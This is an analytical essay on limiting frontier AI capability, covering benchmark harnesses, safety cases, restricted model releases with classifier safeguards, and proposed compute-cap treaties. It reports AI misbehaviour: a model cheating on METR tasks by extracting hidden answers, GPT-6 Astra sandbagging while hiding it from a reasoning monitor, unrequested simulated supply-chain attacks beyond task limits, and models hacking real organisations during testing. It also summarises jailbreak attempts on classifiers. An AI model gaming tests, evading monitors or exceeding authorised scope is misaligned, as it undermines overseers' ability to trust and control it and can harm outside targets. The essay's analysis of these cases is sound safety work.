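Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five ways to improve a model that has already been trained: tools, better prompts, programs that organise its work, methods of choosing among several answers, and new training data. They compared these improvements by converting each into a compute-equivalent gain. For example, if giving a model a browser raises its score as much as using five times the training compute would, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

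Most of the surveyed improvements had the same effect as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some had the same effect as increasing it more than twentyfold. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so upgrading a model that cost $100 million to train would typically cost less than $1 million. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 19 months of progress in training methods, and a twentyfold gain equals almost three years.

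These figures come from a review of existing benchmark results, and the systems in it are old. But the effect still occurs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark, depending on the software around it.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few moves as possible. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. It also determines what the model can remember.

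ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and Astra reached 99.9 per cent with it. The difference was largest at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level of effort.

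OpenAI had found something similar two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the explanation.

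The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. To compare two models, testers should use the same harness for both. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, and this is the fair figure to compare with Sol's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had made the same mistake.

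To check a capability limit, testers should use the harness that gives the highest score, because users will too. If a regulator had limited models to 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have met the limit with one harness and exceeded it with the other, with the same weights.

### Three answers from one set of runs

Results can vary almost as much when the model and its tools stay the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different answers.

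Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
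|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the middle interval is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

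Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know how much honest work a model can do, but it can underestimate the model's ability when the aim is to check that it stays below a limit. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Finding a way into a hidden test suite is also a skill, and a regulator worried about hacking would want to know about it.

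### Arguing that a system is not able

Developers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest safety case for an AI system is an inability argument, in which developers argue that the system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, even if somebody wants it to.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, explains how to build such an argument for cyberattacks. Developers start with risk models, which describe how an attack might happen. They use these to derive proxy tasks that they can test safely, decide on the test conditions, and connect the results to the original claim.

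Suppose the concern is that a novice could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The attack requires breaking into a network, so the developer builds a practice network with similar weaknesses and asks the model to break in. If the model fails, this supports the conclusion that it couldn't enable the attack only if the practice network is no harder to enter than the hospital's and the novice has no easier route. The testers must also have given the model at least the tools, time and attempts an attacker would have, and have fine-tuned it if an attacker could. Password-locked models can help check whether the testers' methods of drawing out abilities are good enough. If a method can't recover an ability that the testers hid themselves, its failure to find a dangerous one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

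*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers must justify the threshold as well as the tests. Showing that a model scores below the threshold is no use if models below it can do serious harm.

METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard this evidence can be to get. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls "Critical". Its own measurement wasn't robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence about a model that departs from it. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between Sol and Astra, which ARC Prize called a step change. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on its private information. METR says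 it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How much margin, and for how long

A model is safely below a dangerous level only if its score is far enough below to cover measurement error and any improvements users could make later. If the dangerous level were a time horizon of 30 hours, METR's usual estimate for Sol would be well below it, but the upper end of the confidence interval would be above it.

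Compute-equivalent gains offer a rough way to allow for later improvements. Suppose a developer estimates that a model would become dangerous if it were trained with 50 times as much compute. An improvement equivalent to 20 times the training compute would leave a margin of only 2.5 times. If a second improvement were equivalent to 5 times the compute and the gains multiplied, the total would be 100 times, twice the limit. The calculation is only approximate, because real gains may overlap and Davidson and colleagues found that different improvements help with different tasks.

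The margin has to be largest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Roger and Greenblatt argue that developers should judge such a model by what it could do with the best supporting software that people or AI systems will build over several years. A company that runs a model on its own computers can allow a smaller margin, because it decides which tools the model gets and can take them away.

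An inability argument also goes out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety case largely holds until the next design change. AI systems change more often and in less visible ways. After a hospital has carefully tested an application, the company that supplies the underlying model might update that model without notice. New prompts, fine-tuning and supporting software can also change what the system does.

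Developers can state in advance what would invalidate the argument. When METR evaluated an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on its previous finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain serious risks. It applied that finding only because it saw no changes in the model's tools and access, architecture or training incentives that would affect those risks. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for Sol.

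Once a system has a dangerous ability, no new test can restore the argument that it is safe because it lacks that ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that systems will eventually have such abilities if AI keeps improving. Developers will then have to show that their safeguards prevent people from using those abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

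## Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra: capable models released with limits

In 2026, two companies released models with a dangerous ability that they withheld from most of their customers. In June, Anthropic released a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Neither model is a superintelligence. Anthropic's was not close to replacing the company's own research staff, and OpenAI put Astra below its "High" threshold for AI that can improve itself.

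### One model under two names

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them. Fable 5 is for the general public. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and went to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend critical software.

The safeguards that separate the two are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, and for work on building leading language models. For cybersecurity, a detector that reads the model's internal signals checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the older, weaker Claude Opus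 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal by default.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable's safeguards too broad so that it could release the model sooner. Fable hands over most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. More than 95 per cent of sessions involve no handover, but most people never ask about subjects such as viruses, so biologists can expect handovers more often. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for a small number of vetted biology researchers, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

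Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same split between a public and a restricted version.

### What the classifiers withhold

Opus 4.8 answers the cyber requests that Fable 5 is blocked from answering, so the limit can be tested: Fable 5 should do no better than Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic also measured the underlying model with the safeguards off, which shows how much better it would do without them.

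| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and turning it into a more serious one than a crash | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of the stages of an attack completed, in the engine of the Chrome browser | 78% | 40% |
| Building a complete working attack, in a test version of Firefox's engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

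The two models are nearly equal at reproducing previously described flaws. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to produce a complete attack, so the classifiers restrict this ability most. In the Chrome test, where nobody tried to bypass the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of the 300 turns allowed.

Several groups then tried to get past the safeguards. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 under its own safeguards. About 100,000 attempts in a public competition on similar safeguards produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more success. They got answers to individual hacking questions within hours,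 and about two days later they sometimes got several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It hopes to notice and repair any breach before anyone can use it widely, which is a sensible aim for a model that runs on the company's own computers.

### A threshold that depends on judgment

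Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model meets Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not meet this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

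The strongest contrary evidence came from a harmless exercise in which teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

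Anthropic gave two main reasons for its decision. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgment was so poor that it carried out plans with flaws it had already noticed. Both reasons are relevant, but neither comes with a number that would settle the matter, and six teams is a very small sample. Another company could conclude from the same results that the model had crossed the threshold. The decision mattered less in practice because Anthropic added the broad biology classifiers anyway.

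### Fable 5's suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

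The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass revealed nothing special. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

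Anthropic explained this with the idea of a safety margin. The classifiers block attacks, ambiguous requests and many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error doesn't let an attack through. By this account, the Amazon researchers had entered the margin without reaching anything dangerous. The explanation is plausible, and the comparison with weaker models supports it, but both come from Anthropic, whose product was off the market.

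Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored low on added ability.

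The government could get both Claude models withdrawn within hours only because Anthropic, unlike the maker of an open-weight model, kept them on computers it controlled.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and released the model two days later.

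OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on the benchmark that produced the Chrome results above. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and exploited two more that nobody had known about. In tests run by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

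Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds aren't comparable. Anthropic has two tiers of cyber risk and put Mythos 5 in the lower one because it judged that the model could not yet run complete, original operations by itself. OpenAI's first condition doesn't require a complete operation. The labels alone could easily lead readers to overestimate the difference between the two models.

The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI trained some of these refusals into the model and added classifiers outside it. Astra refused prompts designed to get past the trained refusals 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success, which is why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts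 that look risky.

A small group of testers got fuller access first. The Daybreak Blue programme was to extend it to more people who defend computer systems. For everyone else, the safeguards can pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The Critical level also restricts OpenAI itself, because the company's rules require safeguards for a Critical model even during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all the model's work with tools and paused any internal work that didn't meet the new rules. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, limit customers, and its own staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily research before the release. Few of the limits in commercial use restrict a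 model's owner as OpenAI's do, though OpenAI wrote its rules and can change them.

OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what Astra can do. When its researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When they also told it to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so these results are not evidence that it underperformed in the real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance if it occurred.

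### What Astra did with the classifiers off

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra sometimes exceeded the limits of the task even when the testers had stated them explicitly.

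If the classifiers stopped every one of these attacks, they would prevent serious misconduct in nearly three out of ten runs in this test. They would prevent less if they missed some attacks. The figure also depends on both whether the model tries an attack and whether it is capable of finishing it, so Sol may have scored lower partly because it failed more often.

OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting decoys nearby, again without the usual safeguards. Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed and OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been much too optimistic. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to its system card saying that the absence of failures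 in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The problem also occurred outside simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed during the summer that their models had hacked real organisations during safety testing, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### A limit the owner can lift

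Anthropic can turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 without further training by switching off some classifiers, as it did for its Glasswing partners on launch day. A model trained without the dangerous material would at least have to learn it first.

The cyber limit doesn't have a fixed level either. Fable passes blocked requests to the most recent Opus model, so whenever Anthropic releases a better Opus, the public gets more cyber ability without any change to Fable's classifiers. Opus models have their own safeguards, but the automated attacker got much further against those.

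The limits on Mythos 5 also depend on keeping its weights secret, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic admits that a determined and well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but said it saw no sign that such states were making this a priority. Astra's trained refusals would remain in a stolen copy of its weights, but researchers removed such refusals from Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

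These safeguards therefore leave the model's latent capability unchanged. They work well at making the model safer to sell, but they don't hold the model itself below any level.

### A boundary on capability and a boundary on access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that public debate mixes up how capable a system may become with who may use it. They propose a separate limit for each. The Capability Boundary is the highest capability and autonomy that anyone should build or deploy. The Accessibility Boundary sets how widely people may use a system below that limit.

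They write C for capability and X for the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. The two limits are

C ≤ C_max and X ≤ B(C, A, D, S),

where A is autonomy, D is how much harm the system could do in its field of use, and S is a measure of its purpose and demonstrated safety. The permitted access B never rises with capability, autonomy or potential harm, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. At C_max it reaches zero.

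An independent body would sort systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, users of research systems would have to provide more identification as the systems became more capable, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems. Each system would go into the highest tier that any of the four measures indicated. For example, a modest language tutor that could act for long periods on delegated authority would move out of the bottom tier because of its autonomy.

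The case for having both a capability limit and an access limit is convincing. Some systems below the capability limit are still dangerous for some people to use, so access to them has to be restricted, but access limits alone would let vetted users run systems that nobody should run. Anthropic and OpenAI have built detailed access limits, but their thresholds are not capability limits in Toh and Jain's sense, since Astra went on sale the same week it crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold.

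The proposal gives less guidance on where to set the boundaries. Toh and Jain take C_max from a companion proposal without giving a figure for it, and they say only in which direction B should move. The tiers also fit Fable 5 badly. Its weights would put it in the top tier, which is only for vetted organisations, yet with the classifiers on it is a fairly safe product for the public. A regulator would have to decide whether to classify the weights or the configuration. Classifying the configuration allows much wider use, but the company could still turn the classifiers off, and without them Fable 5 is a top-tier system.

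Toh and Jain admit that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that some weights will leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They also write that developers' existing frameworks include a commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind, but this was already out of date for Anthropic.

### Commercial pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence that competition can remove a limit, because Anthropic had made the pledge for exactly the situation where keeping it would be difficult.

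Anthropic released its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a small group in April, and in June it offered the public the abilities of a somewhat stronger model, behind classifiers. The classifiers block more than Anthropic wanted because it was in a hurry, and a crude classifier is quicker to build than a precise one. Pressure to loosen the limits comes after release, when customers complain about blocked work. Anthropic has promised to narrow the limits as soon as it can, and each adjustment could let through something that should have been blocked.

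A limit sometimes serves the developer's commercial interest. Fable's classifiers also block work on training pipelines and chip design for leading language models. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers that may lack comparable safeguards. The block also makes Fable less useful to Anthropic's rivals, so it is probably one of the last limits the company would be tempted to remove.

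OpenAI provides the best evidence that a company will make a real sacrifice. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was slowing some of its work. It stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

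Shelving a finished model just before its release is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always win. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product that could expose OpenAI and its customers to lawsuits, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it. OpenAI also still has the weights. A harder test would be a model that behaved perfectly but was too capable, and neither company has yet shelved one for that reason.

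Governments, by contrast, press companies to limit releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such an order can hold back a company that would prefer to sell, but it doesn't bind developers in other countries. Under Anthropic's February policy, a foreign rival catching up would be a reason not to pause.

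## A treaty limit on training compute

A treaty could bind developers in many countries at once. Four researchers at MIRI drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement would therefore start with those two countries and is meant to expand to nearly all the others.

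No government has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. A slightly earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

### What the draft would ban

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits training compute. It measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic on a chip. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

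| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits code, data and an estimate of the FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

A new international technical body would supervise the training and could grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. Companies could keep running their existing models.

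The ban starts below the amount of compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, so the great powers had to scrap dozens of warships.

The approval rule would reach some quite small projects. A common rule of thumb for language models is

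training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The *Deep Ignorance* models each have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. Under the treaty, the experiment would have needed approval from inspectors of two governments, unless the technical body made an exception for safety research.

The draft would also require owners to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Running at half its top speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go unregistered is too slow to be much use for a banned training run from scratch.

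The same 16 chips are fast enough for further training, though. They would reach the 10²³ limit in about 73 days, so someone could download a powerful open-weight model and illegally retrain it within three months on hardware that nobody had to register.

### Aguirre's higher caps

Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, and would also cap the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

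The proposed limits differ so much partly because they are meant to prevent different things. Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute cap won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low, and he relies on liability and regulation for that. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. They also argue that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

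### Why count arithmetic

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute is much easier to predict, because a developer can calculate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, and an inspector can check the calculation.

The chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. One Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much power as a town. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that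 none is a secret data centre.

A limit on a training run also applies to the total compute used across all its chips, unlike Trazzi and Yampolskiy's limits, which apply to a single machine.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years to find the clusters of between 16 and 100. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records may not show where those went.

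### Which checks exist

Most of the ways to find chips are ordinary government work. Confirming what the chips are doing is harder, especially from a distance.

| Check | What it can show | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who bought chips | Usable now, but weak on smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | What is in a building and whether it is switched on | Routine at nuclear sites |
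| Slow cables between chips | That a data centre can run models but not train large ones | Possible with current equipment, as long as training needs fast connections |
| Location tracking through chip software | Where a chip is | Missing from the chips of 2025, and owners could refuse the update |
| Tamper-resistant controls on the chip | How much computation it has done, and for what | Two to five years away in a form that could resist a government |

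The last estimate comes from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Scher and colleagues were not aware of significant progress since then, so they counted the two to five years from late 2025. The conference version of their paper, from July 2026, still describes remote checks as at an early stage.

Aguirre is more optimistic. He argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, since phones and data-centre processors use similar features to lock stolen devices or unlock paid functions. Timing a chip's reply to a signed message can also show roughly where the chip is. If the reply takes a thousandth of a second, the signal can't have travelled more than 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 150 kilometres of the sender.

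Both views could be right, because they rest on different standards. A lock that stops a thief or an ordinary company may not stop a state with its own chip engineers and years of physical access. A treaty between rivals has to meet the higher standard, so for now it would depend on on-site inspectors.

### How long a fixed cap would hold

Even a perfectly enforced cap weakens as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Suppose a dangerous model would need 20 times the cap with the methods in use when the treaty begins. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the model fits under the cap after

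t = log 20 / log g years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use about 3, from a study of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024). In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated about 6, with a lot of uncertainty. The same month, MIRI estimated 16 to 60 for "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an ability falls once some model already has it.

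| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the model fits under the cap | Time until the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

The last column assumes that governments lower the cap just fast enough to keep the same abilities out of reach. Within about one to four years, the cap would fall to the level below which the draft now lets anyone train without permission.

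The catch-up figures may be the most relevant to the treaty, because developers under a cap would mostly be trying to match models that already exist. They could study published methods and learn from the larger models' answers. But nobody has measured any of these rates under a ban on AI research, which would presumably slow them.

Efficiency gains also weaken registration. If efficiency triples each year, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so many home computers could do the same work one to two years later. Aguirre's cap has more room above it, but efficiency gains weaken it in the same way. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit under the treaty's 10²⁴ limit in a little over six years if efficiency triples each year, and in less than two if it grows 60-fold each year.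 Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the largest systems gained efficiency as fast as image recognition has, about 2.5 times a year.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, is another way to stay under the cap. Because the large model has already extracted patterns from raw data, which takes a lot of computation, the small one can acquire some of its abilities with much less.

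The draft counts only the operations used to train the new model. A company could therefore keep running a model from before the treaty and use its answers to train a successor with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, a method called distillation. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and the technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods, so it could forbid distillation in those runs. Inspectors would not monitor smaller runs.

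Aguirre addresses this gap by counting the training of the larger model in the total for any model distilled from it. The rule is sensible but difficult to apply, because the web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and a developer who collects it may not know which model wrote what. An inspector can count the operations in a data centre much more easily than trace the origin of that text.

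### Computation at run time

A cap on training compute also does not limit the computation a model does after training, such as the long reasoning that raised the scores of o1 and o3, or the work of thousands of copies running together.

Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. They call reasoning models an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs, and warn that the treaty could become inadequate if governments wait. Their draft would let inspectors limit the speed of monitored chips in order to tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, but it has no general cap on running models.

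Inspectors wouldn't monitor a cluster of 16 H100s. It has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at eight bits each. Anyone with half a million dollars could run a very large open-weight model around the clock without breaking the treaty.

Scher and colleagues thought it was tolerable to leave existing models running because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 in its own research suggests that this judgment is already out of date. A treaty signed now would leave models like Mythos 5 running, and to stop them from doing AI research, inspectors would have to look at what people ask them to do. Scher and colleagues say this would be much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

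Aguirre's proposal does better here because its cap of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the computation that goes into an answer, including the computation done while answering, and a separate cap limits how fast a system can work. But the speed cap is high. It is set at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token, so in theory it could produce 50 million tokens a second, more than ten million people would produce by talking at once. The speed cap might prevent the most extreme forms of speed superintelligence, but it would still allow a very large AI workforce.

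### A falling cap and a ban on research

The first of the draft's two responses to better training methods is to lower the cap. The technical body would test legally trained models to see what a given amount of computation can now achieve. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could block approval. Keeping the cap tight would therefore require both governments to agree, every year or so, to restrict their own companies further.

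The second answer is to stop the methods from improving. The draft restricts research on

- training methods that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many small sites
- better AI chips
- better ways of making AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this work to supervise and which to ban. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

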